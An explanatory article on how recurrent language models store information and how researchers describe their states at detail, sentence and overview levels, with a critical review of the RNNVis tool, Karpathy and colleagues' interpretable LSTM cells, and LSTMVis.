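# Explaining recurrent language models at detail, sentence and overview level

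## What recurrent models store, and what a level of description is

A recurrent language model is a neural network that reads text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It carries information forward in a stored state that stays the same size however long the text is, and it uses that state to compute a probability for every token that could come next. Most neural language models worked this way until the transformer displaced them in the late 2010s. A transformer keeps a separate record of each earlier token and combines these records using attention, a mechanism that weights them by relevance, so its memory grows with the text.

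The state is therefore an obvious place to look for an explanation of what the model does, because anything a purely recurrent model retains from page one when it reaches page ten must be stored there. But the state is a long list of unlabeled numbers. Ming, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks*, found that a single word generally changes almost every number in the list, and that any one number may respond strongly to a set of words. Researchers have described the state number by number, as it changes through a sentence, and in summary over a document or a whole corpus. These descriptions can disagree, partly because of the model's equations.

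### The hidden state

The simplest recurrent network has one update rule:

h(t) = f(W h(t−1) + V x(t))

Here x(t) is the embedding of token t, a vector that the model has learned for that token. The hidden state h(t−1) is a vector computed from all the earlier tokens. W and V are matrices of weights, and f is a nonlinear function, usually tanh, which maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. W and V are fixed after training, while h changes with each token. Each coordinate of h is called a unit.

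To make a prediction, the network multiplies h by another matrix and applies softmax, a function that turns a list of scores into probabilities that sum to one. A language model does this after every token, while a classifier that sorts reviews into positive and negative may do it only once, at the end of the review.

When a recurrent network reads "the food was not good", the word "not" has already altered h by the time the network reaches "good", and the update combines the embedding of "good" with that altered state. The same word can therefore have quite different effects in different places. This makes recurrence useful, but it also makes a unit harder to explain, because the unit's response to "good" depends on the state the network is in when it reads the word.

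### Gates and the cell state

In the simple network every token sends the whole state through W and tanh again, so old information tends to wash out. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber designed the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, in 1997 to ease the difficulty of training networks with this problem. It has a second stored vector, the cell state c, and it changes c through gates, which are values between 0 and 1:

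c(t) = f(t) ⊙ c(t−1) + i(t) ⊙ c̃(t)

h(t) = o(t) ⊙ tanh(c(t))

The sign ⊙ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate. The forget gate f(t), which has nothing to do with the function f above, sets how much of the old cell state survives; despite its name, a value of 1 keeps everything. The input gate i(t) sets how much of the candidate c̃(t) enters the cell state, and the output gate o(t) sets how much of the result appears in h. The network computes each gate from the previous hidden state and the current token, for instance i(t) = σ(Wᵢ h(t−1) + Vᵢ x(t)), where σ is the sigmoid, a function whose output always lies between 0 and 1. The candidate has the same form with tanh in place of σ. (Ming and colleagues print the second equation without its tanh; the form above is the usual one.)

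Suppose, using invented numbers, that a unit of the cell state is 0.8, the forget gate is 0.9, the input gate is 0.1 and the candidate is −0.5. The new value is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × (−0.5) = 0.67. A small difference in the forget gate makes a large difference to how long a trace of the text lasts. If nothing more enters, ten further tokens reduce a value of 0.8 to about 0.28 with the forget gate at 0.9, but only to about 0.72 with it at 0.99.

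An LSTM thus has two vectors to read, and they can differ greatly. If a unit's output gate is nearly 0, the unit can hold a large value in c while its value in h is close to 0. Ming and colleagues base their account of LSTMs on changes in c because they take c to hold the long-term memory and h to serve for output. The gated recurrent unit (GRU), a common relative of the LSTM, has only the vector h. It blends the old state with a candidate to make each new state, and a gate sets the proportions.

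### Matrix states

Newer recurrent layers store far more, and update it more simply. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, write the update of the Mamba family of models schematically as

s(t) = A s(t−1) + B x(t)

y(t) = C s(t) + D x(t)

A determines what survives of the old state, B what the current input adds, and C what the layer reads out. D carries the input directly to the output y(t), bypassing the state. Mamba computes several of these quantities from each input, so they act partly as gates. Once A is known, the layer multiplies the old state by it, without the tanh that the simple network applies to the state between tokens.

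The state in such layers is typically a matrix, and Gated DeltaNet, a widely used design, shows why. In Young (2026), in *WriteSAE*, its update reads

S(t) = α(t) (I − β(t) k(t) k(t)ᵀ) S(t−1) + β(t) k(t) v(t)ᵀ

For each token, the layer computes a key vector k and a value vector v. The product k vᵀ is a matrix with one row for each coordinate of k and one column for each coordinate of v. The number α is a forget gate for the whole matrix, β sets the strength of the update, and I is the identity matrix. At a later token, the layer reads the matrix with a third vector, a query.

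Suppose α = β = 1, the state is a two-by-two matrix of zeros, and a token arrives with key (1, 0) and value (3, 5). The layer adds a matrix whose top row is (3, 5) and whose bottom row is zero. A query of (1, 0) then returns (3, 5), and a query of (0, 1) returns (0, 0). If another token arrives with the same key and the value (2, 2), the factor in brackets clears the top row before the layer writes (2, 2) there. The layer works rather like a lookup table, except that real keys overlap, so updating the value for one key disturbs the values for others.

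A token's write is the change it makes to the matrix. Young's experiments concern the part that the token adds, β k vᵀ. The matrix is so large that inspecting its entries one by one, as earlier work did with LSTM units, is unpromising. One of Ming and colleagues' LSTMs had 600 cell-state units per layer. Each layer of the Qwen3.5 model that Young studied runs several copies of the mechanism, called heads, side by side, and a single head has a state of 16,384 numbers. A single entry is also not a natural thing to interpret, since it mixes contributions from many writes.

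Qwen3.5-9B, an open model from Alibaba, has three Gated DeltaNet layers for each attention layer, according to Qwen's model card. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning interleaves Mamba-2 layers with mixture-of-experts layers, which use only part of their weights for each token, and adds a few attention layers (NVIDIA, 2026). Looped transformers are recurrent in a different sense, because they send a text through the same layers several times and so repeat over depth rather than over tokens.

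In these hybrids, information also travels outside the recurrent state. At each token position, successive layers read and add to a vector called the residual stream. Wang and Reid point out that the residual stream belongs to a single token, whereas the recurrent state compresses all the text so far. The attention layers also store their own records of earlier tokens, so even a perfect account of the recurrent state would leave out part of the hybrid's memory.

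### Three choices behind the word "level"

The terms detail, sentence and overview come from RNNVis, the visual tool that Ming and colleagues built for comparing recurrent networks. Anyone describing a network has to make three separate decisions, although the terms suggest a single scale.

The level of a description depends on three things. The first is the span of text it covers, which may be a token, a phrase, a sentence or a document. The second is the part of the model it covers, which may be a unit, a group of units or the whole state. The third is the amount of averaging. A description may concern one occurrence of a word in one text or give a mean over every occurrence in a corpus.

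| Description | Text span | Part of the model | Averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit's average response to "not" | Token | Unit | Every "not" in a corpus |
| Changes in a group of units through one sentence | Sentence | Group of units | None |
| Path of the whole state through a review | Document | Whole state | None |

The average response to "not" is the most detailed of these descriptions in two respects, but it is also the most heavily averaged. It is the mean change in the unit when the model reads "not", which Ming and colleagues call the expected response. If the unit rises by 0.6 at half of the occurrences and falls by 0.6 at the other half, its expected response is zero, and someone with only that figure would wrongly conclude that the unit does not respond to the word.

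A description of one sentence keeps such differences. Ming and colleagues trained a GRU on restaurant reviews and sorted its units into two groups. They gave it the sentence "I love the food, though the staff is not helpful", and then the same two clauses in the opposite order. At the word "though", the group associated with negative words changed much more when the praise came first. An average over all occurrences of "though" would have merged the two cases. But the comparison covers only two sentences, so it doesn't show how often the pattern holds.

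The path of the whole state through a review covers more text and more of the model, though still without averaging over texts. An analyst can't view a path in 50 or 16,384 dimensions, so they have to pick two or three directions to plot, and the plot omits any changes in the others. Such a plot is most informative when the state moves along only a few directions, as it would if the network kept a running total of sentiment along a line of stable states (a line attractor).

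The choices also combine in ways the three names do not cover. For example, one can follow a single unit through a long document, or record how one occurrence of "not" changes the whole state, and neither is simply more detailed than the other.

In RNNVis, an "overview" is a view of a whole model, which the user can compare with another model. The term causes the most confusion because it seems to mean a long stretch of text. Ming and colleagues build this view from the expected responses of units to single words. They group units and words that go together, so one group of units may turn out to respond mainly to prepositions. The result draws on the whole corpus, but its text span is one word, so it cannot show what the state held after the third sentence of a particular review. A reading of that review could show this, but it might not apply well to the next review.

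### Three tests of a description

A description at any level can be wrong, and different checks catch different errors.

A person should be able to read a description, because that makes it usable. Ming and colleagues explain a unit by listing the words to which it has the largest expected responses, positive or negative. In an LSTM with 200 units per layer, the lists for two units contained verbs such as "buy" and "sell", and these units stored the information with opposite signs. These lists are readable, but readability is weak evidence that a description is true. People are good at finding themes in short lists of words, and a short list leaves out the many other words to which the unit also responds.

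The description should also predict behaviour on text that was not used to make it. Researchers often use a probe, or diagnostic classifier, which is a small classifier trained to predict a property of the text from the model's state. They might record the state after thousands of sentence openings, label each subject as singular or plural, train the probe on some of the examples and test it on the rest. If the probe does well on the test, the state contains the information in a form that the probe can extract. This does not show that the model uses the information, because the probe is trained separately.

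Predictions about the model's own output are harder to get right. The usual overall score for a language model is perplexity, which is e raised to the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Lower is better, and a model that always divided its probability equally among 100 tokens, including the correct one, would score 100. A 600-unit LSTM that Ming and colleagues trained on newspaper text scored 93.5 on the test set. If someone replaces part of a model with a simplified version built from a description, the rise in perplexity measures what the description left out. But perplexity is an average over a corpus, so it can hide a complete failure on a rare construction.

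The most demanding test is to change the part described and see whether the output changes as predicted. The crudest such change is an ablation, in which the experimenter removes part of the model or sets it to zero. To measure the effect on a single prediction, researchers often use KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions p and q over the possible next tokens:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p log(p / q)

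The sum runs over all tokens, and the result is zero only when the distributions are identical. If the intact model gives two words a probability of 0.5 each, and the altered model gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence of the altered distribution from the original is about 0.37, using natural logarithms. Swapping p and q generally gives a different number.

A large divergence proves little by itself, because damaging almost any part of a network changes its output. The change must therefore be "as predicted", and the experiment needs controls. Wang and Reid, for example, compare removing directions they believe to be meaningful with removing random ones. Young goes further and derives a formula for how much a small addition to the matrix state will later raise or lower a given token's score. In a small Qwen3.5 model, the formula accounted for about 98% of the variation in the measured changes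 (the median over eight learned patterns). This is unusually precise for work on language models, but eight patterns are not many, and Young reports that the formula failed on Mamba-2.

A description may pass the other tests and fail this one. Wang and Reid used a lens, a map from an internal state to the model's vocabulary, to find concepts that a model needed for an answer but had not been asked to state. For example, a model might need the concept Brazil to name a language, so changing Brazil to Mexico inside the model should produce "Spanish". Often the altered models output the new concept itself, which in this example would be "Mexico". The lens had found something readable, and the edit changed the output, but not in the way an account of the model's reasoning would predict.

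Averages are also hard to test this way. An experimenter can reset a unit or delete a write at one position in one text, but the model doesn't store an expected response anywhere that could be removed. Testing a claim about a corpus therefore requires repeating the intervention in many texts and looking at the spread of the effects as well as their mean. If the experimenter looked only at the mean, a unit that pushes the output one way in half of the texts and the opposite way in the rest would appear to do nothing, just as it did when the experimenter only read its value.

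## RNNVis: the same models read at three levels

RNNVis is an interactive program that displays the state of a trained recurrent network alongside the words that change it. Ming and colleagues built it for people who train such networks and want to know why one does better than another. Earlier tools such as LSTMVis plotted the values of a few units the user picked. This leaves most of the network unseen when each layer has hundreds of units, so RNNVis starts from each unit's average response to each word.

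RNNVis lets users make comparisons at three levels. At the detail level, they compare how the units respond to two or three words. At the sentence level, they compare two sentences read by the same network, and at the overview level, two whole networks. In the two main case studies, one researcher used the program to explore language models trained on newspaper text, and another used it to explore a sentiment classifier. Both had helped to design RNNVis and are co-authors of the paper, so the case studies show what the program can do for people who already know it well.

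### Detail: a factor for each word, then an average

The method begins with some algebra from Murdoch and Szlam (2017), in *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks*. Take a network that classifies a review after its last word, word T. For each class i, softmax computes the score exp(uᵢ · h(T)), where uᵢ is the class's vector of output weights, and then divides it by the sum of the scores for all classes. The state starts at zero, so the final state equals the sum of all the changes along the way:

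h(T) = Δh(1) + Δh(2) + … + Δh(T), where Δh(t) = h(t) − h(t−1)

The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, which gives

exp(uᵢ · h(T)) = exp(uᵢ · Δh(1)) × exp(uᵢ · Δh(2)) × … × exp(uᵢ · Δh(T))

Each word now has one factor. A factor above 1 raises the score of class i, and a factor below 1 lowers it. Suppose uᵢ · h is 0.5 after the first word of a two-word review and −0.3 after the second. The first word's factor is e^0.5, or about 1.65, and the second word's is e^−0.8, or about 0.45. Their product is e^−0.3, or about 0.74, which matches the final value of uᵢ · h.

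The split is exact for any series of vectors that starts at zero, so its exactness is no evidence that it credits the right words. In the example, the factor would be the same whether the second word was negative or the network was erasing what it stored at the first word. Murdoch and Szlam had a related problem with their LSTM version, which multiplies the changes in tanh(c) by the final output gate. A word could receive a high score for information that the forget gates removed before the end of the text. They found that this often produced false positives and moved on to a version that includes the forget gates.

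A factor also measures the change in the score, not in the probability. If a word doubles the score for "positive" but triples the score for "negative", the probability of "positive" falls.

Ming and colleagues keep only the change Δh from this algebra. They call it the model's response to the word, and its mean over all occurrences of a word w is the expected response:

s(w) = E[Δh(t) | word t is w]

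Suppose a word occurs three times and a unit changes by −0.6, −0.4 and +0.1. The expected response is the average, −0.3, which has the wrong sign for the third occurrence. RNNVis's detail view can reveal such cases because it also plots the spread of the responses, with one band for the middle half and a wider one from the 9th to the 91st percentile. In an LSTM with 600 units per layer, the response profile of "she" closely resembled that of "he", while that of "for" looked quite different.

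The word lists that explain single units, however, use only the averages. They also leave out the output weights, which connect Δh to a prediction, so they show which words move a unit but not how the unit affects the output. A unit with strong responses can look important in its list even if its output weights are close to zero. For an LSTM, the lists are even further removed from the output, because they are based on changes in c, and much of that change may never reach h.

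A unit's expected response to a word is also hard to interpret because it equals the mean state after the word minus the mean state before it, which depends on what usually precedes the word. Suppose "the" and "a" push a unit up to 0.5 on average and any noun brings it back to about 0.1. The unit's expected response to "company" is then −0.4, and so is its response to "bank". The unit looks like a noun detector, but one could equally say that it responds to articles. Words of the same class tend to follow the same kinds of word, so some of the resemblance between their expected responses comes from the text. That part would probably appear even in an untrained network. Ming and colleagues attribute the resemblance to how the trained model updates its state, but they report no untrained network for comparison.

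Rare words add noise to the averages. For the newspaper models, the program estimated these averages from the test set of the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of newspaper text. *Recurrent Neural Network Regularization* (Zaremba, Sutskever and Vinyals, 2014) reports that this set has 82,000 words in total and a vocabulary of 10,000. That is about eight occurrences per vocabulary word, and since words like "the" occur far more often than that, many averages must rest on only a few cases.

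### Overview: word clouds and memory chips

With 600 units and 10,000 words, there are six million expected responses. To make them viewable, Ming and colleagues build a graph whose nodes are the words and units. A line joins each word to each unit, weighted by the unit's expected response to the word. An algorithm then divides words and units into groups at the same time, so that most strong lines connect words and units in the same group.

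An invented example with four words and two units shows what the algorithm is looking for:

| Size of response | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| "with" | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| "for" | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| "would" | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| "could" | 0.0 | 0.5 |

If "with" and "for" are grouped with unit 1, and "would" and "could" with unit 2, the lines within the groups have a total weight of 2.0 and the lines between the groups total 0.3. Any other way of grouping two words with each unit gives a higher total between the groups.

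No fast method is known for finding the best division of a large graph. *Co-clustering Documents and Words Using Bipartite Spectral Graph Partitioning* (Dhillon, 2001) solves an easier problem, in which each node gets a position on a line instead of a group label. The method divides each entry in the table by the square roots of its row total and column total, then computes singular vectors, which pick out the main patterns in the scaled table. The second pair of singular vectors gives the positions of the rows and columns. Nodes with similar positions go into the same group, and further singular vectors give extra coordinates when the user wants more than two groups.

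RNNVis draws each group of words as a word cloud and each group of units as a "memory chip", a rectangle of small squares, one for each unit. When the user clicks a word, the squares turn orange for units that respond positively to it and blue for units that respond negatively.

In the smallest newspaper LSTM, with 200 units per layer and ten groups, one cloud contained "with", "for", "by" and "as", and another contained "would", "could", "should" and "will". A third mixed adjectives, determiners and possessives such as "her" and "its", all of which can introduce or describe a noun. The model was never trained on parts of speech, so it had picked up some grammar by predicting words, or at least its state changed in ways that track grammar.

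The groups make the network look more orderly than it is. *SpectralCoclustering* in scikit-learn, a common implementation of Dhillon's method, puts every row and every column in exactly one group, even though a single word changes almost every unit in the network. "Offer" has to go in one word cloud, although it can be a noun or a verb. The user also chooses the number of groups, so the existence of ten groups is not a finding about the LSTM.

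Negative responses cause another problem, because Dhillon devised the method for tables of word counts, which are never negative. Ming and colleagues do not explain how they handled this. By their formula, the link that the program draws between a memory chip and a word cloud is the average of all the signed responses between them. If the two units with opposite responses to "buy" and "sell" landed in the same chip, with responses of, for example, +0.5 and −0.5, the link would average zero and disappear from the screen, even though both units respond strongly. For the small LSTM, the program also hid every link weaker than a fifth of the strongest one.

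An appendix applies the same view to LSTMs trained on about a million words of Shakespeare. "Hath", "dost" and "art" appeared in the same cloud as "have", "do" and "are". Most of the old words the paper compares with modern equivalents had similar response profiles, but "thou" and "you" did not. An expert in classic literature explained to Ming and colleagues that "thou" was singular and informal, while "you" was plural and polite. The difference is also to be expected because the model predicts the next word, and "thou" takes "art" or "hast" where "you" takes "are" or "have".

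Ming and colleagues also compared the two layers of a Shakespeare model. The second layer's word clouds looked more uniform in their parts of speech, and fewer of its units responded strongly to a given word. They conclude that the first layer builds abstract representations and the last layer builds ones more specific to the task. They judged the clouds by their colours and did not report what share of each cloud belongs to its most common part of speech, which would have been easy to calculate.

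### Sentence: what a group holds, changes and keeps

At the sentence level, RNNVis uses the actual state values instead of averages. It still groups the units as in the overview, because a separate curve for each unit would be unreadable. It computes several totals for each group and each word.

The aggregate information of a group is a pair of numbers, the sum of its positive values and the sum of its negative values. The updated information is the change in each of these sums since the previous word. The preserved information measures how much of the old values is still there:

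β(t) = Σ |h(t−1)| × clip( h(t) / h(t−1) )

The sum is over the units in the group, and "clip" sets ratios below 0 to 0 and ratios above 1 to 1. A unit that halves therefore preserves half of its old value, a unit that grows preserves all of it, and a unit that changes sign preserves none.

Take a group of two units that goes from (0.8, −0.5) to (0.4, 0.2).

| | Before the word | After the word | Change |
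|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Unit 2 | −0.5 | 0.2 | +0.7 |
| Sum of positive values | 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| Sum of negative values | −0.5 | 0.0 | +0.5 |

The aggregate information after the word is (0.6, 0), and the updated information is (−0.2, +0.5). Unit 1 preserves 0.4 and unit 2 preserves nothing, so the preserved information is 0.4. RNNVis divides this by the group's current total, ignoring signs, which is 0.6. The result is 0.67, meaning that two thirds of the group's current information was there before the word. Dividing by the old total of 1.3 instead gives 0.31, the share of the old information that survived. The two ratios are easy to confuse, but a group can have a high value for one and a low value for the other.

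RNNVis draws each word of the sentence as a small bar chart with one bar per group. The height of a bar shows the aggregate information, a coloured cap shows the updated information, and a marker above the bar shows the preserved share.

These quantities measure the size of the numbers, not information in the technical sense. Suppose a unit were always 0 after a singular subject and 1 after a plural one. It would be equally informative in both cases, but by this measure it would store nothing after a singular subject.

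The totals can also make a group look unchanged when its units move strongly in opposite directions. To find which groups respond most to a word, RNNVis adds the two parts of the updated information and takes the absolute value. In the example this gives 0.3, although the two units moved by 0.4 and 0.7, or 1.1 altogether.

The measure of preserved information has a related weakness in the simple recurrent network, which recalculates its whole state at each word. A unit may be 0.4 before and after a word because the network kept the value or because it happened to compute 0.4 again. For LSTMs and GRUs, Ming and colleagues suggest using the gates instead of the clipped ratio. The gates are a more direct measure because they determine how much of the old value enters the new one.

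### Newspaper models: does the LSTM's slower state explain its lead?

For the first case study, Ming and colleagues trained five two-layer language models on the Penn Treebank.

| Model | Units per layer | Validation perplexity | Test perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small LSTM | 200 | 118.6 | 115.7 |
| Medium LSTM | 600 | 96.2 | 93.5 |
| Large LSTM | 1,500 | 91.3 | 88.0 |
| Simple recurrent network | 600 | 123.3 | 119.9 |
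| GRU | 600 | 119.1 | 116.4 |

The researcher put the simple network and the medium LSTM side by side. In the overview, the simple network's memory chips had much stronger colours, meaning larger expected responses. When both models read the sentence "The company said it planned to offer a number of common shares in exchange", the coloured caps were much larger for the simple network. In the detail view, its responses to the word "offer" were also more scattered than the LSTM's. Ming and colleagues describe the LSTM as lazy in updating its cell state and suggest this may contribute to its better long-term memory.

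The observation held at every level, but this is weaker support than it seems, because all the views plot changes in the same stored vector, averaged or added up in different ways. If the changes are small for most words, they will look small in every view.

It also matters which vectors the researcher compared. For the simple network, RNNVis shows changes in h, the only state it has, while for the LSTM it shows changes in the cell state c. From the update rule,

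c(t) − c(t−1) = (f(t) − 1) ⊙ c(t−1) + i(t) ⊙ c̃(t)

The LSTM's cell state c changes little when the forget gate is near 1 and the input gate is near 0. The simple network has no gates to hold a value still. Jozefowicz, Zaremba and Sutskever (2015), in *An Empirical Exploration of Recurrent Network Architectures*, call c the LSTM's "slow" state and h its "fast" state. Comparing the slow state of one model with the only state of another partly guarantees the result. RNNVis can also display the LSTM's h, and comparing that with the simple network's h would have been fairer.

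The case study can't show whether slow change makes the LSTM better, because it includes no intervention. Its heading refers to an ablation of an LSTM, but nothing is removed. Jozefowicz and colleagues did train LSTMs with one gate removed at a time, using the same text and dropout, which sets random values to zero during training to keep the model from memorising its data. The full LSTM reached a test perplexity of 81.4, compared with 82.3 without the output gate and 85.1 without the input gate. Without the forget gate, perplexity was 100.8, worse than the 97.7 of a simple tanh network.

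An LSTM without a forget gate keeps all of its old cell state at every word and can only add to it. If keeping old values were enough, this model should have done well. The LSTM also seems to need to discard some values, and measuring how little the state changes per word doesn't show whether it discards the right ones. Jozefowicz and colleagues describe the forget gate as relatively unimportant for language modelling, which fits their smaller models without dropout better than it fits these figures.

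The claim about the GRU has less support. Its responses were scattered too, but Ming and colleagues found their shape and range closer to the LSTM's than to the simple network's. They suggest this may explain why GRUs and LSTMs perform similarly, a finding they cite from Jozefowicz and colleagues. In their own table, however, the GRU and LSTM do not perform similarly. The GRU's perplexity is 3.5 points better than the simple network's and 22.9 points worse than that of the LSTM of the same size.

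The cited paper does not support the claim. Jozefowicz and colleagues found that the GRU beat the LSTM on every task except language modelling, the task in question. Their small models without dropout were almost level on it, but in the larger models with dropout the GRU did worse, scoring 91.7 against the LSTM's 81.4. If the GRU and LSTM displays did look alike, this suggests that two models can have similar distributions of responses and still differ greatly in how well they predict text.

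Some of the differences in the table may be due more to the number of trainable weights than to the architecture. An LSTM layer has four sets of weights, one for each of its three gates and one for the candidate. A GRU layer has three sets and a simple layer has one, so networks with 600 units each have quite different numbers of weights. Jozefowicz and colleagues instead compared models with the same total number of weights.

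The RNNVis models were also only moderately well trained. Zaremba and colleagues had already reached 82.7 with a 650-unit LSTM and 78.4 with a 1,500-unit one, against 93.5 and 88.0 for the comparable models in RNNVis. Their 200-unit LSTM without dropout scored 114.5, almost the same as the small LSTM in the table. The simple network in RNNVis scored 119.9, while Jozefowicz's team got 97.7 from the same kind of network. The behavior RNNVis finds in its simple network may therefore reflect poor tuning more than how simple networks behave in general.

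### Yelp reviews: finding a fault

In the second case study, Ming and colleagues took 20,000 short reviews from a set of more than four million Yelp reviews. They counted one or two stars as negative and four or five as positive, and left out three-star reviews. They used 80% for training and 10% each for validation and testing. A single-layer GRU with 50 units classified 88.6% of the test reviews correctly.

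The researcher set the number of groups to two, hoping for one positive and one negative group, and the program produced roughly that. "Never" and "not" appeared in one word cloud, and "love", "awesome" and "helpful" in the other. Each group of units also encoded the opposite sentiment with the opposite sign, so neither group was limited to one sentiment.

He or she then turned to the sentence level and the two restaurant sentences with "though", where the group associated with negative words changed much more when the praise came first. Ming and colleagues take this to mean that the GRU had learned to treat the same word differently in different contexts. The GRU's equations offer a duller explanation. With z for the gate and h̃ for the candidate, the change at each word is

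Δh(t) = z(t) ⊙ (h̃(t) − h(t−1))

Suppose that at "though" the gate is 0.5 and the candidate is 0.3 in both sentences. If a unit was at −0.5 after the praise, it rises by 0.4. If it was at 0.2 after the complaint, it rises by only 0.05. The response is eight times larger in the first case only because the unit started further from the candidate. The real gate and candidate also depend on the previous state, so the GRU may well have learned something about contrast. Finding out would require recording the gate and the candidate at "though" in many sentences. It would also help to know how the GRU classified the two sentences, but RNNVis did not display the model's predictions alongside them, a feature that one of the people later interviewed about the program requested.

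The fault showed up in the overview, where the negative cloud lacked words such as "bad" and "worst" that the reviews contained. The researcher suspected that the model handled negative reviews less well than positive ones. A check of the code showed that the data had about three positive reviews for every negative one. Ming and colleagues balanced the data by over-sampling (repeating examples of the rarer class) and retrained the GRU. "Rude", "worst" and "bad" then appeared in the negative cloud, and test accuracy rose to 91.91%.

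The overview revealed the fault because it displayed the vocabulary of a whole class at once, which made a gap in it visible. A user at the detail level could have looked up "worst" and found a weak response, but only after thinking of that word. The detail view was useful afterwards, when it showed that nearly every unit in the new model responded to "worst" and "excellent" in opposite directions. The sentence level did not help to find the fault. If anything, it was reassuring, because the "though" comparison made the faulty model look sensitive to context. None of the views identified the cause, which the researcher found by inspecting how the data had been prepared. A count of the labels would also have revealed it.

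The improvement is hard to assess. Ming and colleagues write that they balanced "the dataset", but it is unclear whether this included the test set. If the test set stayed the same, errors fell from about 230 to about 160 out of 2,000, which is more than chance would readily produce, though each figure comes from a single trained model. If they balanced the test set as well, the two accuracies are not directly comparable, because a classifier that always answers "positive" would be right 75% of the time with three positive reviews to each negative one, but only half of the time on a balanced set. And if they repeated reviews before dividing the data, copies of the same review could have ended up in both the training and test sets, which would inflate the second accuracy. Separate accuracies for positive and negative reviews would have tested the diagnosis directly, but the paper gives only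 the overall figures.

Two published machine learning researchers and two graduate students, all from outside the design team, tried the program on the same pair of GRUs. After a tour and a presentation of the newspaper case study, they explored both GRUs and guessed which one performed better. All four correctly chose the second model and explained that it captured more of the obviously negative words. This does not show that people can generally rank networks by looking at them, because four random guesses would all be correct one time in sixteen, and the participants judged only one pair of models with one conspicuous difference. No comparison group tried the same task with accuracy figures, error lists or training logs. One of the researchers at first mistook the memory chips for different layers of the network.

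## Single cells that follow quotation marks, line length and sentiment

An expected response describes how a unit's value changes at one word, averaged over a corpus. Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015) had earlier taken a more direct approach in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*. They followed one unit's value through a whole passage of any length, without averaging.

### Colouring a text with one unit

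Karpathy and colleagues trained simple recurrent networks, LSTMs and GRUs to read and predict text one character at a time. There are only about a hundred possible characters, and some, such as a closing bracket, depend on a character that came much earlier. The researchers trained all three types on Tolstoy's *War and Peace*, with about 3.3 million characters, and on 6.2 million characters of C code from the Linux kernel. The networks had one to three layers, with roughly equal numbers of weights for each type.

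They then coloured each character in passages of text by the value of tanh(c) for a single unit of the LSTM's cell state, which they call a cell. The colours run from red at −1 to blue at +1, so if a cell is high inside quotation marks and low outside them, quotations appear in a different colour from the rest of the text.

One cell did behave like this. Another started each line at a high value and fell slowly with every character until the line break. Lines in the *War and Peace* file are about 70 characters long, so the falling value is useful for predicting the next break. In the kernel code, some cells were active inside comments or inside the brackets after "if", and the value of one cell rose with indentation depth.

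The quotation cell stayed on through a passage of about 230 characters. This is surprising because training traced errors back over only 100 characters, so it could not directly teach the network to store information for longer than that. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that such cells develop on short quotations and then also work on longer ones.

To hold a value for that long without renewal, a cell needs a forget gate very close to 1. A gate of 0.99 leaves only 10% of the value after 230 characters, while a gate of 0.999 leaves 79%. Karpathy and colleagues counted how often each gate was above 0.9, and described cells as "nearly perfect integrators" if their forget gates were almost always above that level. But a value still fades quickly with a gate at 0.9, so the count doesn't show that these cells have long memory. The coloured passage is better evidence, although it can't show whether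 the cell holds the value by itself or other units keep renewing it.

Most cells could not be interpreted this way. The paper gives no percentage, but Karpathy informally estimated that about 5% had learned something interpretable. The paper also shows selected passages instead of an error rate, so a reader cannot tell whether the quotation cell also switches on outside quotations or misses some of them. It would have been easy to label every character in the test text as inside or outside a quotation and count how often the cell's activation matched the label.

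### Testing long-range memory

A readable cell shows that the network stores information about distant text, but not that this information improves its predictions. To test whether it does, Karpathy and colleagues compared their networks with n-gram models. An n-gram model predicts the next character from counts of what followed the same few characters in the training text, so it can't use anything earlier. The longest n-gram model they tested used the previous 20 characters.

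On *War and Peace*, the 20-character model had an average loss of 1.195, and the best recurrent network, a GRU, had 1.077. These correspond to perplexities of about 3.3 and 2.9 per character. The gap alone does not prove that the GRU uses information from further back, because it might make better use of the last 20 characters.

In the workshop version of their paper, Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2016) list the carriage return and the quotation mark among the ten characters in *War and Peace* on which the LSTM had its largest advantage. The line-length and quotation cells would help to predict these two characters. In the kernel code, the LSTM did much better on brackets and white space.

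In C code, a closing brace ends a block. Karpathy and colleagues grouped closing braces by their distance from the matching opening brace and averaged the probability that each model assigned to the correct character. Up to 20 characters, the LSTM was only slightly better than the n-gram model. Its advantage increased until about 60 characters and then slowly shrank. This is good evidence that the LSTM uses text more than 20 characters back, though not necessarily the opening brace itself, since other features of the code might also make a closing brace likely. The test measures the whole network, so it doesn't identify the units responsible.

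An analysis of errors on *War and Peace* helps show how much the long-range cells matter. Karpathy and colleagues counted an error whenever the model gave the correct character a probability below 0.5. By this measure, the best LSTM made errors on 42% of the test characters. They then removed the errors one category at a time, though the size of each category depends on the order of removal.

| Kind of error | Share of the best LSTM's errors |
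|---|---|
| An n-gram model with at most nine characters gets it right | 18% |
| The word appeared in recent text | 6% |
| The word is rare or absent in the training data | 9% |
| The character follows a space, quotation mark or line break | 37% |

The LSTM could keep track of being inside a quotation for 230 characters, but it made little use of words that had just appeared. If it failed to predict the letters of "Mary" the first time, it almost always failed in the same way when the name came up again a few words later.

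The smallest LSTM made about 44,000 more errors than the best one, which had 26 times as many weights. A short n-gram model could correct about 36,000 of these extra errors. Most of the benefit of size therefore came from better short-range prediction, which the coloured passages do not explain.

### LSTMVis: searching for a group of units

Checking coloured passages one unit at a time is slow and misses any property that several units share. *LSTMVis* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2016) instead plots every unit's value as a curve over the text and lets the user select a phrase and set a threshold. It then finds the units whose values stay at or above the threshold at every word of the phrase.

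Suppose the user selects "a little prince" in a text where the preceding word is "of", and the network has three units with these invented values:

| | "of" | "a" | "little" | "prince" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Unit 2 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Unit 3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

With a threshold of 0.3, LSTMVis selects units 1 and 2. Unit 3 falls below the threshold at "little". The user can also require that a unit be off just before the phrase, just after it, or both. Requiring units to be off at "of" removes unit 2, which was already on, and leaves unit 1, which switches on with the phrase.

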